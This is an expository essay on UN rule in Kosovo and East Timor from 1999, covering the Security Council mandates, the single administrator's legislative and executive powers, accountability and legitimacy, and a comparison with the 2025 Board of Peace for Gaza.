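# UN Rule in Kosovo and East Timor as a Precedent for Government by an International Body

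## The two UN governments and the terms needed to judge them

In 1999 the United Nations (UN) took over the government of Kosovo and East Timor. Kosovo was a province of Serbia, then part of the Federal Republic of Yugoslavia. Indonesia had ruled East Timor, half of an island at the edge of the Indonesian archipelago, since the mid-1970s. In each place one UN official held the power to make laws, run public services and appoint judges. This official was called the Special Representative of the Secretary-General in Kosovo and the Transitional Administrator in East Timor; here, "the administrator" refers to either one. The UN Interim Administration Mission in Kosovo (UNMIK) governed from June 1999 until 2008, when Kosovo's own authorities declared independence and brought a constitution into force. UNMIK still exists, with a small staff and a different job. The UN Transitional Administration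 in East Timor (UNTAET) governed from October 1999 until East Timor became independent on 20 May 2002.

The two cases also interest people who ask whether an AI system could govern under an international mandate, because in both, outsiders gave a government nearly all the powers of a state over people who could not vote it out.

### The events of 1999

Kosovo has an ethnic Albanian majority and a Serb minority. Serbia, under Slobodan Milošević, reduced the province's autonomy in 1990, and in February 1998 war broke out between Yugoslav forces and the Kosovo Liberation Army (KLA), an Albanian guerrilla movement. NATO began bombing Yugoslavia on 24 March 1999, after Yugoslavia rejected a proposed autonomy agreement. The two sides reached a deal on 9 June, and the next day the UN Security Council adopted resolution 1244, which provided for a UN civil administration and a separate international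 security force. That force, the NATO-led KFOR, entered Kosovo on 12 June, and the Yugoslav army and Serbian security forces had left by 20 June.

Kofi Annan, then UN Secretary-General, described conditions in Kosovo in a United Nations (1999) report of 12 July. Almost half of a population of about 1.7 million had fled abroad during the previous year, and perhaps as many as 500,000 more had left their homes but stayed inside Kosovo. The refugees returned quickly, more than 650,000 of them by 8 July. They found dead telephone lines, closed schools and two idle power stations. The courts had stopped working, largely because many of their Serb staff had gone.

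The KLA moved back into all parts of the province, and Albanian groups tried to take over local government offices, hospitals and media outlets. Sergio Vieira de Mello, a Brazilian UN official and acting administrator for the first weeks, announced on 20 June that he would perform the executive functions of government and that nobody could change the authority in a public institution without UNMIK's approval. Bernard Kouchner of France replaced him in July, and Vieira de Mello went on to govern East Timor from November. Meanwhile the make-up of Kosovo's population was changing as Serbs left, many of them after killings, abductions and arson by Albanians. The Yugoslav Red Cross had registered about 58,000 displaced people from Kosovo by the time of Annan's report. On 20 July RFE/RL (1999) quoted a UN refugee agency spokeswoman's estimate of around 150,000 in Serbia and some 22,000 in Montenegro.

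East Timor came under UN rule after a vote. In January 1999, President B. J. Habibie of Indonesia announced that if the East Timorese refused an offer of autonomy within Indonesia, his government would recommend letting the territory leave Indonesia. On 5 May, Indonesia and Portugal, the former colonial power, signed agreements under which the UN would organise the ballot while Indonesia kept responsibility for security. Annan recounted in the United Nations' *Question of East Timor* (1999) that Indonesia rejected proposals to disarm paramilitary groups and withdraw some of its troops before the vote. On 30 August, 98.6 per cent of registered voters took part, and 78.5 per cent of the votes were against autonomy.

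The worst violence followed the announcement of the result on 4 September. Militias that wanted East Timor to remain part of Indonesia, helped by parts of the Indonesian army and police, killed many people, looted and burned towns, and drove hundreds of thousands from their homes. Annan described the damage town by town in the United Nations' *Report of the Secretary-General on the situation in East Timor* (1999), dated 4 October. Almost every building in Dili, the capital, was damaged. Ainaro and Cassa were completely destroyed, and about 70 per cent of six other towns had been burned down or flattened, while Baucau had only minor damage. UN staff also saw departing Indonesian soldiers set fire to buildings, including their own. The violence had displaced over 500,000 of the 890,000 inhabitants. A later United Nations report put the share at 75 per cent, or about 670,000 people.

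An Australian-led force, INTERFET, began to land on 20 September with Indonesia's agreement and had about 8,000 personnel in the territory by 25 October, according to a United Nations (1999) report on its operations. By then almost nothing remained of the Indonesian administration, because judges, prosecutors, police and civil servants had left. Indonesia's legislature revoked the law of annexation on 20 October, and five days later the Security Council set up UNTAET.

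Indonesia had given up its claim to East Timor before the UN began to govern there. Yugoslavia had not given up Kosovo, and the Security Council left open the province's final status, meaning whether it would become independent or remain part of Serbia. The legal scholar Simon Chesterman argues in *You, the People* (2003) that this difference mattered a great deal. In East Timor, he writes, UN officials could answer complaints about slowness and waste by pointing to an agreed goal and a timetable. In Kosovo they had neither, and people came to blame the UN for standing in the way of self-determination.

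A United Nations (2000) background note lists staff figures for both missions on 1 August 2000. The estimate of ruined housing in Kosovo comes from *Kosovo Crisis Update* (1999), a bulletin of the UN refugee agency, UNHCR.

| | Kosovo | East Timor |
|---|---|---|
| Population before the upheaval | 1.7 million (1998 estimate) | 890,000 |
| People displaced | 800,000 abroad, up to 500,000 inside | over 500,000 |
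| Damage | about 70,000 homes damaged or destroyed; much of the north untouched | Dili and most other towns heavily damaged, two completely destroyed |
| UN mission | UNMIK, from 10 June 1999 | UNTAET, 25 October 1999 to 20 May 2002 |
| Military personnel in the mission | 37 (KFOR was separate) | 8,084 |
| UN police | 3,969 | 1,268 |
| International civilian staff | 964 | 803 |
| Local civilian staff | 3,421 | 1,848 |
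| Proposed budget, July 2000 to June 2001 | $461.4 million | $584.1 million |

The budgets are hard to compare because only East Timor's paid for an army. Civilian staffing is a somewhat fairer comparison. Both governments were thinly staffed, with about one international official for every 1,100 inhabitants in East Timor and one for every 1,800 in Kosovo. The Kosovo count probably leaves out staff employed by the European Union and the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, which ran parts of UNMIK.

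They also filled up slowly. UN planners raised their target for police officers in Kosovo from about 3,100 to 4,718. Baroness Scotland, speaking for the British government, said that 1,809 were in place on 17 November, five months into the mission, and that full strength was expected by April 2000 (Hansard 1999). KFOR soldiers were still responsible for law and order in 40 per cent of the province. The August figure in the table shows that the UN missed the April date. UNTAET stayed large almost to the end, with 6,281 troops and 737 international civilians in March 2002, weeks before independence (United Nations 2002). UNMIK now reports a total of 374 people.

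### What transitional administration is, and what it is not

A transitional administration is the temporary government of a territory by an international body that holds some or all of a state's powers. UN Peacekeeping's website describes UNMIK's task as "unprecedented in complexity and scope". The description is fair as to scope, but international bodies had governed territories before. Between the world wars the League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, governed the Saar, a coal-mining region on the Franco-German border, through an international commission until the inhabitants voted to rejoin Germany. In 1962 and 1963 the UN ran West New Guinea while the territory passed from the Netherlands to Indonesia. A UN mission in Cambodia in 1992 and 1993 exercised some civil authority in addition to its work on elections. Another governed Eastern Slavonia, the last Serb-held part of Croatia, from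 1996 to 1998. Jacques Paul Klein, who headed that mission, later praised its mandate for being only thirteen sentences long, which he reduced to six measurable objectives.

Chesterman adds Namibia in 1989 and 1990 to the series and finds it a little disingenuous to treat Kosovo and East Timor as exceptions that will never recur. The list supports him on the principle, but the UN held more power in Kosovo and East Timor than in the other cases. By his account, it held what was in effect sovereignty in East Timor for over two years, while in Cambodia it had held only a share of civil authority.

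Peacekeeping in its original form is much more limited than governing a territory. Soldiers enter with the consent of the warring parties, stay impartial, use as little force as they can, and leave government to whoever was already governing. In August 2000 the UN force in Cyprus had 1,219 soldiers and 42 international civilians, while UNMIK had 37 military personnel and 964 international civilians. During the 1990s peacekeepers took on wider civilian tasks, and some missions received mandates under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which lets the Security Council take binding measures to restore peace. Governing a territory went further than these expanded missions.

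The UN nonetheless classified its two governments as peacekeeping operations. According to a United Nations note of August 2000, UNMIK and UNTAET accounted for over half of the international civilian staff and nearly half of the estimated yearly cost of the 14 operations then running. Chesterman calls the arrangement a historical accident. He writes that states and UN officials were reluctant to accept temporary government as a proper task for the organisation, so they could not agree to build a permanent capacity for it, and the peacekeeping department continued to handle it.

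Military occupation is a closer comparison, since an occupier also governs people who did not choose it. Its legal basis is the Hague Regulations of 1907 and the Fourth Geneva Convention of 1949. An occupying power must restore public order and safety as far as possible and see to food, medical supplies and sanitation. It must also largely preserve existing laws and institutions. On Chesterman's reading, it may change local laws only as far as its own security requires and has little freedom to alter state institutions. A transitional administration exists to change laws and institutions, so it needs another source of authority, which in most cases has been the Security Council. Both UN administrators kept existing law as their starting point, but they could amend, suspend or repeal it for purposes far beyond their own security.

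Chesterman nevertheless writes that UNMIK governed through military occupation. He seems to mean that soldiers had imposed the regime, whatever lawyers call it. His wording is a useful reminder that a Security Council resolution changed what the ruler could lawfully do but may have changed less for someone at a KFOR checkpoint.

Under the trusteeship system, which the UN used for certain territories after the Second World War, a single state governed each territory and the UN supervised that state. In Kosovo and East Timor the UN governed directly, so the administrators and the Security Council that supervised them belonged to the same organisation. Chesterman still sees something trustee-like in the relation between the international officials and the inhabitants, and he thinks the UN should have admitted this openly instead of talking about local "ownership". He argues that if local people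 could really have been in control, there would have been no need for a transitional administration, and that insincere talk of ownership only bred frustration and suspicion.

Bull (2008), in *No entry without strategy*, defines state-building as an intervention meant to create a stable, democratic and viable state, mainly by building up the state's institutions. Outsiders can attempt this by advising or funding a local government, but in Kosovo and East Timor the UN governed directly to pursue it. Bull counts both among the most extensive state-building missions. Chesterman doubts that direct rule suits the purpose, calling it a benevolent autocracy and an uncertain foundation for legitimate government afterwards.

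### Accountability and the right to rule

Accountability means that others can see what a power-holder does, demand reasons for it and impose consequences. Publishing a ministry's accounts changes little if nobody can question the minister or remove her. A parliament that can dismiss ministers but never sees the accounts has little basis for deciding whom to dismiss.

It also matters to whom an administrator is accountable. Under Annan's proposal for East Timor, in the United Nations report of October 1999, authority belonged to the Security Council, which vested it in the Secretary-General, and the administrator exercised it. Annan appointed the administrator and reported to the Council on his work. Annan wrote that UNTAET would have to exercise its authority on behalf of the people of East Timor, but they had no place in this chain of authority. He promised them a permanent dialogue and,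 until elections, advisory bodies at every level. An administrator in that position can be fully accountable to the UN and hardly at all to the East Timorese, and most of the criticism of both missions concerns accountability to the people they governed.

Legitimacy is the right to rule. People's belief that a ruler has that right is more clearly called "popular acceptance". A government can hold office lawfully and still be widely hated, and an armed movement can be popular without having any right to give orders. Opinion polls and demonstrations are evidence of acceptance, but showing that a ruler has the right to rule takes an argument about law, consent or how the ruler uses power. Chesterman ranks acceptance above good intentions, provided people accept that power is being used for clear and achievable ends. That is probably sound advice on how to make a mission work, but it does not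 settle whether the mission was entitled to govern.

Some of the evidence for acceptance was weak even at the time. UNHCR reported that Dennis McNamara, its envoy and a deputy head of UNMIK, told a UN meeting in July 1999 that the return of more than 700,000 refugees was an "unequivocal vote of confidence in the future of Kosovo". But people who go home after a war have reasons unrelated to who governs there.

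The East Timorese ballot is much better evidence, and it also bears on the right to rule. Under the agreement of 5 May, if voters rejected autonomy, authority would pass to the UN and a transition to independence would follow. UN staff had translated and distributed the text before the vote, so those who voted against autonomy could have known that UN rule came next. But voters could only accept or reject autonomy. Nobody asked them how long the UN should govern, with what powers, or who could overrule it, and the two states that signed the agreement were Indonesia and Portugal. The inhabitants of Kosovo had no vote on their arrangement, which NATO, Yugoslavia and the Security Council settled in two days in June.

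## The mandate and the powers of a single administrator

The two administrators got their powers from the UN Charter, through the Security Council and Secretary-General Kofi Annan. Member states agree in the Charter to carry out the Council's decisions, and the Council can use Chapter VII once it determines that a situation threatens the peace. It made that finding for both Kosovo and East Timor, and each time relied on Annan to set up a government.

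The Council had only loose control over the choice of administrator. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1244 (1999)* (1999) asked Annan to appoint the administrator for Kosovo in consultation with the Council. Annan wrote on 2 July that he intended to appoint Bernard Kouchner. Hasmy Agam, the Council's president that month, replied in his *Letter dated 6 July 1999 from the President of the Security Council* (1999) that the members had seen this and "take note of the intention". In the United Nations report of 12 July, Annan dated the appointment to 2 July, before the Council had replied. Diplomats may well have settled the name privately beforehand.

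In *Security Council resolution 1272 (1999) on the situation in East Timor*, the Council simply welcomed Annan's intention to appoint an administrator. Neither this resolution nor the one on Kosovo contains a rule on how an administrator could lose the post.

### The wording of resolutions 1244 and 1272

The Council wrote the two mandates less than five months apart, and they differ a good deal. The source for the Kosovo vote is the UN Security Council's catalogue record, and the source for the East Timor vote is Rutsch's *East Timor*.

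| | Resolution 1244 (Kosovo) | Resolution 1272 (East Timor) |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted | 10 June 1999, 14 votes to none, China abstaining | 25 October 1999, unanimously |
| Powers | an "interim administration"; no mention of making law | all legislative and executive authority, including the administration of justice |
| Direction | substantial autonomy within Yugoslavia, pending a settlement | self-government; independence appears in the preamble |
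| Troops | a separate force run by member states, with NATO | up to 8,950 troops and 200 observers inside the mission |
| Consulting the inhabitants | no duty | the Council "stresses the need" |
| Reports to the Council | within 30 days, then "at regular intervals" | within three months, then every six months |
| Duration | 12 months, then on until the Council decides otherwise | until 31 January 2001 |

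The most important difference between the two mandates is the power to make law, which the Security Council expressly granted only for East Timor. For Kosovo it listed eleven responsibilities, most of them practical, such as policing, rebuilding infrastructure, protecting human rights and getting refugees home. One was to perform "basic civilian administrative functions where and as long as required". That phrase understates the role of the UN administration, which by November 1999 had set up a fiscal authority and begun to regulate banks.

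Annan closed this gap himself. In his report of 12 July he wrote that the Council had given UNMIK authority over the territory and people of Kosovo, and that all legislative and executive powers would "therefore" belong to UNMIK. The administrator would also be the final authority on interpreting his own powers. According to the international lawyer Carsten Stahn in *Accountability And Legitimacy In Practice*, the UN had done something similar in Cambodia, where the head of the mission decided for himself how much control over Cambodian ministries was necessary. The Council could still have overruled Kouchner with another resolution, but in day-to-day business he decided how far his mandate went.

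In East Timor the order was reversed. Annan published his design for the mission on 4 October, and the Council adopted its objectives and structure three weeks later, at a meeting that lasted an hour and 42 minutes (United Nations, 1999). So in both territories Annan, or his staff, worked out the powers that his own appointee would hold. One practical reason is that the planners worked for him. The Council let his reading of resolution 1244 stand in July and accepted his plan for East Timor in October, so it never drew up its own account of what a UN government should and should not be able to do.

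The Council gave the Kosovo mission political tasks that were hard to reconcile. It reaffirmed Yugoslavia's sovereignty and territorial integrity and told the mission to promote substantial autonomy inside that state. It also told the mission to organise elections and provisional institutions, help along a political process to determine Kosovo's future status, and oversee the handover to whatever institutions a settlement produced. Kouchner therefore had to build ministries without knowing which country they would belong to. Vieira de Mello's six tasks in East Timor were broader and vaguer (security, effective administration, help with civil and social services, relief, support for self-government, conditions for development), but the Council had noted in the preamble that the East Timorese had expressed a clear wish to move towards independence under UN authority.

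The Council mentioned consulting the people governed only in the case of East Timor, and then in weak terms. The resolution "decides" to set up UNTAET and give it full powers, but it only "stresses the need" to consult the East Timorese, so the administrator could ignore their advice without breaking any of the resolution's rules. The stated purpose of consultation was to let UNTAET carry out its mandate effectively, so the Council treated it more as a way of governing well than as something owed to the inhabitants.

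The clauses on duration had large effects. A Council decision of this kind needs nine votes out of fifteen, and any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can block it. The Kosovo mission, UNMIK, continues until the Council decides to end it, so a single permanent member can keep it in place, and it still existed in 2026. The East Timor mission would lapse unless the Council renewed it, which meant a single permanent member could have ended it. The German international lawyer Boris Kondoch writes in *The United Nations Administration of East Timor* that the Council extended the mandate for another year on 31 January 2001, the day it was due to lapse. The Council had to extend it again for the mission to last until independence in May 2002.

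East Timor could in principle have lost its government if Council members had quarrelled over an unrelated issue and failed to renew the mandate. Kosovo did not face that risk, but the Council never had to review its mandate again, and a member unhappy with how UNMIK governed could not use an expiry date to bargain for changes. The expiring mandate seems clearly better for accountability, because it gave the Council a fixed occasion to examine what the administrator had done and change the terms.

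The administrators also differed in their authority over soldiers. The Council told Kouchner to "coordinate closely" with KFOR, whose commanders took no orders from him. Vieira de Mello had authority over troops from 28 February 2000, when the Australian-led force handed over command. On paper, he was the more powerful of the two, because he held civil power and, through his force commander, controlled most of the armed force in the territory.

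### What Belgrade and Jakarta agreed to

The Council does not need a state's consent to act under Chapter VII, and Kondoch holds that both UN governments rested on Chapter VII rather than on agreement between the parties. The Council still took some care to record the agreement of Yugoslavia and Indonesia.

Yugoslavia's government accepted the principles of a settlement on 3 June, in the eleventh week of a NATO bombing campaign that, according to *Security Council Authorizes UN Presence in Kosovo* (1999), lasted 78 days. Under the paper presented in Belgrade the day before, which the UN Security Council attached to resolution 1244, NATO would suspend its attacks only if Belgrade accepted the terms, and only after a verifiable withdrawal had begun. Yugoslav forces would have, for example, seven days to leave Kosovo completely and 48 hours to move air defence weapons more than 25 kilometres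 away.

In return, Belgrade received assurances that Kosovo would have autonomy "within the Federal Republic of Yugoslavia" and that a small number of Yugoslav and Serbian personnel, in the hundreds rather than the thousands, could return. They could clear mines, liaise with the international missions, and keep a presence at Serb heritage sites and key border crossings. Belgrade also agreed to be replaced by an interim administration "to be decided by the Security Council", whose powers others would define later.

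Consent given under those conditions is weak evidence of whether Belgrade thought UN rule was rightful. It is better evidence of what Belgrade believed it had agreed to, which was the subject of the dispute that broke out in July.

Indonesia consented in several steps. It signed agreements with Portugal in May, met with Portugal and the UN on 28 September, and its legislature accepted the result of the vote in October. Indonesia was not being bombed, but it was under pressure that had built up over a longer time, and part of that pressure was legal. The UN General Assembly had classed East Timor as a non-self-governing territory since 1960, and between 1975 and 1982 it passed several resolutions calling on Indonesia to withdraw. The Security Council had demanded the same in 1975 and 1976, although, as Kondoch points out, it never condemned the invasion as aggression and took no further steps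 when Indonesia stayed. After Indonesia lost the referendum, its soldiers took part in a campaign of destruction. On 15 September the Council found a threat to the peace and authorised a multinational force to take all necessary measures.

The Security Council held the Indonesian authorities responsible in resolution 1272 for the safety of refugees in West Timor and for curbing the militias in the camps, even though Indonesia had already agreed to leave East Timor. Vieira de Mello nonetheless governed without a rival sovereign, unlike Kouchner, who had one from his first weeks.

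### Every power in one office

Kouchner signed UNMIK's *Regulation No. 1999/1* (1999) on 25 July and, according to UNMIK (1999), presented it at a press conference in KFOR's headquarters. In effect, this short regulation is a constitution that provides for only one officeholder.

The opening section gives UNMIK all legislative and executive authority in Kosovo, including the administration of the judiciary, which the administrator exercises. He may appoint or remove anyone in the civil administration, including judges. Earlier laws continue to apply only where they do not conflict with human rights standards, UNMIK's mandate or any regulation he issues. UNMIK also administers all Yugoslav and Serbian state property in Kosovo, including money and bank accounts. His regulations stay in force until UNMIK repeals them or institutions created under a political settlement replace them.

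The clause on judges was harsher than what Annan had outlined two weeks earlier. His July report allowed the administrator to remove an official whose service proved incompatible with the administration's mandate and purposes, and required him to promote the independence of the courts. Section 1 of the regulation omitted both the condition for removal and the duty to promote judicial independence. Kouchner may never have intended to dismiss judges for their rulings, but any judge who read the text could see that he had the power to.

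Vieira de Mello signed UNTAET's *Regulation No. 1999/1* (1999) on 27 November. It was evidently based on the Kosovo regulation, since the clause on powers is almost identical, but it makes some improvements. It obliges the administrator to "consult and cooperate closely with representatives of the East Timorese people", which turns the Council's advice into a duty, though there is no penalty for breaching it. It names seven human rights instruments, where the Kosovo regulation refers only to internationally recognised standards. It also abolishes the death penalty and ends the use of six Indonesian laws, including those on subversion and national security. It goes further than the Kosovo regulation in one respect, by putting UNTAET in charge of abandoned private property as well as the property of the Indonesian state.

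Each administrator backdated his first regulation to the day of the Security Council's resolution, by 45 days in Kosovo and 33 in East Timor. In Kosovo this was probably useful because it gave a legal footing to three decrees that Vieira de Mello had already issued as acting administrator there. The decrees set up a body for judicial appointments, named its members, and appointed prosecutors and judges.

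Kouchner used the same technique again in December. By then Albanian judges were objecting to applying Serbian law, the dispute over which laws applied in Kosovo had become serious, and he signed a new rule on the subject. UNMIK's *Regulation No. 1999/25* (1999), which has two operative sentences, repealed the old rule with effect from 10 June. After the repeal, the clause on applicable law that people in Kosovo had lived under for six months had legally never existed. A parliament can also pass retroactive laws, but only after a debate and a vote.

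Jarat Chopra, who had run UNTAET's office of district administration, compared the UN's position in East Timor to that of "a pre-constitutional monarch in a sovereign kingdom". He had lost sympathy with the mission, so the comparison may be partly polemical, but it describes the legal texts reasonably well. Its main omission is that the administrator had a superior who could replace him.

Human rights standards were the one limit that both regulations placed on everyone who held public office, but it is less clear that they bound the administrator himself. In December 1999 Kouchner issued a further regulation on applicable law for Kosovo. According to *Reviewing Governmental Acts of the United Nations in Kosovo* (2007), it did not expressly require the administrator to observe those standards or his legal instruments to comply with them.

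Belgrade objected before Kouchner had signed his first regulation. Jovanovic (1999), in *Letter dated 19 July 1999 from the Chargé d'affaires a.i*, forwarded a protest by Momir Bulatović, the Yugoslav prime minister, against Annan's report. Bulatović argued that resolution 1244 provided for autonomy inside Yugoslavia, meaning local control of matters such as language, education and culture. He said the administrator had no power to decide which Yugoslav laws were valid in Kosovo, take over state property, or interfere with the currency, taxes and customs. He also complained that giving one official legislative, judicial and executive functions violated the separation of powers.

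Parts of Bulatović's argument are weak. He accused Annan of inventing a "people of Kosovo", but the phrase is in paragraph 10 of the resolution, which he cites in the same passage. His view that Yugoslav administrative and judicial bodies should carry on unhindered is also hard to reconcile with the terms his government had accepted, which let a few hundred Yugoslav and Serbian personnel return for four narrow functions that did not include running courts or ministries. The Council had also charged the mission with maintaining law and order, which it could not do for long without some power to change the law.

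Other parts of the complaint have more force. Resolution 1244 did not mention legislative power, and it reaffirmed Yugoslav sovereignty. A lawyer could reasonably read it as letting UNMIK administer Kosovo under existing law and change that law only where a listed task required it. Annan's report included a similar limit, allowing the administrator to change laws "to the extent necessary" for his functions or where they conflicted with the mission's aims. But the administrator also interpreted his own mandate, so the limit depended on his restraint. The criticism about the separation of powers accurately described the arrangement, though a government led by Milošević's allies was poorly placed to make it.

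The protest led to no visible change in the text. Kouchner signed his regulation six days after the date of the letter, and its clause on state property kept almost the same wording that Bulatović had rejected.

### How a regulation came into force

Neither founding regulation describes how to draft a law. Each requires only that the administrator approve and sign it and that it state when it takes effect. The missions worked out the steps before signature as they went along.

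In Kosovo, Kouchner created a joint administrative structure in January 2000 through a regulation of UNMIK (2000), and an Interim Administrative Council of local leaders and UN officials then began discussing drafts. UNMIK's press release from that year, *Interim Administration Council Continues Setting Up JIAS Departments*, records that the council endorsed drafts creating departments of justice and public services, which would start work once Kouchner had signed the drafts. Another, *IAC Endorses Four Draft Regulations*, reports that at a single meeting the council endorsed rules on an ombudsperson, travel documents, a post and telecommunications department and the budget for the whole territory. Endorsing so much at one meeting suggests that most of the drafting and argument happened elsewhere, though members may have seen the texts earlier.

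A draft regulation on local government took longer. The council discussed it for several weeks before endorsing it, according to UNMIK's *IAC Endorses Regulation on Municipal Administration*. It would then take effect if the UN in New York approved it and Kouchner signed it. Regulation 1999/1 does not mention approval from New York, and under published law Kouchner could legislate alone. But in practice, officials at UN headquarters reviewed drafts first and could delay them, and nobody in Kosovo could question those officials about it.

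So a regulation in Kosovo passed through roughly these stages from 2000:

1. UNMIK staff prepared a draft. Annan's plan for the mission included a senior human rights adviser who was to check it against international standards.
2. The Interim Administrative Council discussed the draft and, if it agreed, endorsed it.
3. UN headquarters in New York approved the text.
4. The administrator signed it and fixed the date on which it took effect.
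5. UNMIK published it in Albanian, Serbian and English. The English text prevailed if the versions differed.

Internal checks came late in East Timor. Kondoch reports that UNTAET set up a Legislation Committee only in autumn 2000, about a year into the mission. Its members, drawn from the cabinet, the legal adviser's office, and the judicial, human rights and gender affairs units, reviewed drafts and advised Vieira de Mello's cabinet. A council of East Timorese members could by then propose and amend regulations, but he made the final decision. He could also skip this process. After police held a Japanese man, Takeshi Kashigawa, for 18 days for criticising the independence leader Xanana Gusmão, Vieira de Mello issued an executive order that defamation was not a criminal offence. Most people would welcome the result, but it meant that one man decided what was a crime, after an arrest had embarrassed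 the administration.

The administrator could stop a regulation by refusing to sign it, and UN headquarters could stop it by withholding approval. The Security Council could have overridden either of them, subject to the veto. Local councils could object and delay. RFE/RL (1999) reported that Kosovo's first such council would advise by consensus and that Kouchner would decide when there was none. Courts were in no position to stop a regulation. Under the founding regulations, new regulations overrode any older law that conflicted with them, so judges had little except human rights standards to measure them against, and the administrator could also remove the judges.

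The preamble to UNTAET's first regulation includes the words "after consultation with representatives of the East Timorese people". The League of Nations' commission in the Saar headed its decrees with a similar phrase about the people's elected representatives. Stahn quotes a 1923 protest in which Saar party leaders wrote that people regarded the phrase as "an insult and designed to mislead", because the commission listened only on secondary matters. Kondoch criticises UNTAET more mildly, finding that it failed to involve the East Timorese in its early decisions and changed course when criticism grew.

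Publication was patchy, and people cannot obey or contest a law they have not seen. Vieira de Mello established an official gazette only on 29 December 1999, in UNTAET's *Regulation No. 1999/4* (1999), after legislating for a month. His first regulation promised versions in English, Portuguese and Indonesian, with translations into Tetun, the most widely spoken local language, "as required". Of the thirteen regulations numbered 24 to 36 for the year 2000, the UN's online list has nine in English alone, three also in Indonesian and one also in Portuguese. None is available there in Tetun. The nine in English alone include the transitional rules of criminal procedure and a ban on certain land transactions. Printed translations may have existed that were not put online, but Kondoch, writing in 2001, found still no central record or archive of the laws in force.

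Kosovo's record was better organised, but its online texts had no legal standing. According to UNMIK's *Official Gazette* page, the printed gazette is the only official source.

Kondoch counts four UNTAET regulations in 1999, 36 in 2000 and 22 in the part of 2001 he covers, which add up to 62, although he gives a total of 51. UNTAET used these regulations to create a court system, a tax regime, a civil service and a currency, and only one person in the territory had to agree to them.

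### Whether the Council may hand over a government at all

The legal objection to these powers predates both missions. In 1951 the legal theorist Hans Kelsen wrote that the Charter does not authorise the UN to exercise sovereignty over a territory that is not a trust territory. Kondoch notes that Kelsen did not elaborate, but his reasoning probably rested on the Charter's two chapters on trusteeship. They provide for agreements, stated aims and a system of supervision, and Article 78 excludes territories that have become UN members. These safeguards would seem to have little point if the Security Council could govern any territory it chose under Chapter VII.

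Kondoch replies that Article 78 rules out only trusteeship for member states and does not forbid the UN to govern by some other arrangement. He also thinks the principle of non-intervention does not prevent UN government, since Article 2(7), which protects a state's domestic affairs, expressly exempts enforcement measures under Chapter VII.

That leaves the question of which power in Chapter VII covers running a government. Kondoch places the soldiers under Article 42, on military action, and the civil administration under Article 41, on measures that do not involve armed force. Article 41 is not an obvious fit, because its examples, interrupting trade, transport and communications and breaking diplomatic relations, are all things that member states do to put pressure on another state. But the article's wording is that such measures "may include" these examples, and judges have read the list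 as illustrative. They did so in the *Tadić* case in 1995, when the appeals judges of the international criminal tribunal for the former Yugoslavia rejected a defendant's challenge to the Council's right to create the tribunal.

Kondoch also cites the Council's practice. After the 1991 Gulf War it set up commissions to mark out Iraq's border, destroy its prohibited weapons and compensate the victims of its invasion of Kuwait. It then created criminal tribunals for the former Yugoslavia and Rwanda, with priority over national courts. He concludes that the Council can override national and local government structures.

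The tribunals are the closest analogy, and they help answer the objection that the Council cannot delegate powers it does not have, such as the power to legislate for Kosovo. The Council is not a court, but it created courts. If it may set up a body with powers that it does not itself exercise, so long as the purpose is to restore peace, then it can also set up a civil administration. The analogy is weaker on scope, because a tribunal tries a defined list of crimes under a fixed statute, whereas an administrator deals with anything from murder to bus services and writes the rules himself. Practice is also slightly circular evidence, since it shows mainly that the Council had done such things before and that states tolerated it.

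The objection is stronger for Kosovo than for East Timor. The UN had never accepted Indonesia's title to East Timor, so no recognised sovereign stood to lose anything there. In Kosovo, the Council displaced a state's government while reaffirming that state's sovereignty in the same document. Kondoch also observes that the Council found a threat to peace in East Timor based on the humanitarian catastrophe alone, which he says had happened only in Somalia and Rwanda before. He accepts the finding because the Charter sets no limit on the Council's discretion here. He is probably right legally, but this means the condition for using Chapter VII restrains the Council very little.

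Kondoch rejects the view that the Security Council stands above international law. The Charter requires it to act in accordance with the UN's purposes, which include respect for human rights, and it cannot override peremptory norms, the small set of rules from which no state may depart. He finds that the law of military occupation does not bind UNTAET, because UNTAET was never at war with the East Timorese and its authority came from a lawful mandate. Australian troops in the force that preceded UNTAET had applied that law only as a guideline.

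This answers Kelsen fairly well, and the case for the Council's power to set up a temporary government now looks stronger than the case against it. But Kondoch lists limits on the Council, and through it on the administrator, without identifying a court in which an inhabitant of Dili or Pristina could have invoked them. Stahn goes further, writing that the UN was reluctant to set up institutions that could independently review its administrations, and that it treated those administrations as international organisations, with the usual privileges and immunities, even while they did the work of a state.

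Lawyers often called the resulting regulations *sui generis*, meaning of their own kind. Stahn finds this label unsatisfactory and thinks a regulation could be both an act of the UN and part of the territory's domestic law. The classification matters because domestic courts and constitutional limits can apply to domestic law but normally not to acts of the UN. Stahn comes close to suspecting that officials called the regulations unique as a pretext for not treating them as domestic law.

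### Resolution 2803 and the Board of Peace in Gaza

The Security Council returned to this kind of arrangement on 17 November 2025, when it adopted resolution 2803 on Gaza. The resolution endorsed a plan to end the conflict, with a transitional authority called the Board of Peace and an international stabilisation force. *Imagining Gaza, Thinking Kosovo*, by Qerim Qerimi, compares the text with resolution 1244. Qerimi teaches international law in Pristina and served on Kosovo's legal team when the International Court of Justice considered its declaration of independence. He thinks that UN rule in Kosovo worked despite its faults.

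He finds the two resolutions similar in structure. Both have annexes with political principles and provide for a civil and a military presence. No Council member voted against either, though China abstained on Kosovo, and China and Russia abstained on Gaza. The Gaza stabilisation force has tasks close to KFOR's, including border security, demilitarisation and the protection of civilians.

The civil side is rather different because the Board is a legal person in its own right, whereas UNMIK and UNTAET were parts of the UN. The Council describes it as "a transitional administration with international legal personality". It is therefore outside the line of command that ran from the Council through Annan to Kouchner, and the Council's control over it depends mainly on the terms of the resolution and on the Council's ability to agree on a new one. The veto, which protected UNMIK from closure,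 would also let a permanent member block new instructions to the Board.

On Qerimi's reading, the Board's powers are narrower than UNMIK's. It coordinates reconstruction, handles finance, pursues political reform and prepares for the return of the Palestinian Authority, while a committee of Palestinian technocrats runs daily administration under its supervision. In 1999 the UN put its own officials in charge of departments and brought local people in afterwards. Starting with a local committee avoids that mistake, if the committee can work in Gaza and has some say over money and policy. Qerimi regards Palestinian ownership from the outset as the crucial question. If the members only carry out the Board's decisions, they will be in a similar position to the East Timorese councillors of 2000, who could advise and amend but not decide.

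Qerimi also contrasts UNMIK's "broad consensus" with the Gaza plan's close association with the United States, and he expects the Board's legitimacy to depend on how fairly and openly it works. The contrast is real, but it somewhat overstates the consensus in 1999. NATO had been at war with Yugoslavia until the day of the resolution, and within six weeks Belgrade was accusing UNMIK of exceeding its mandate.

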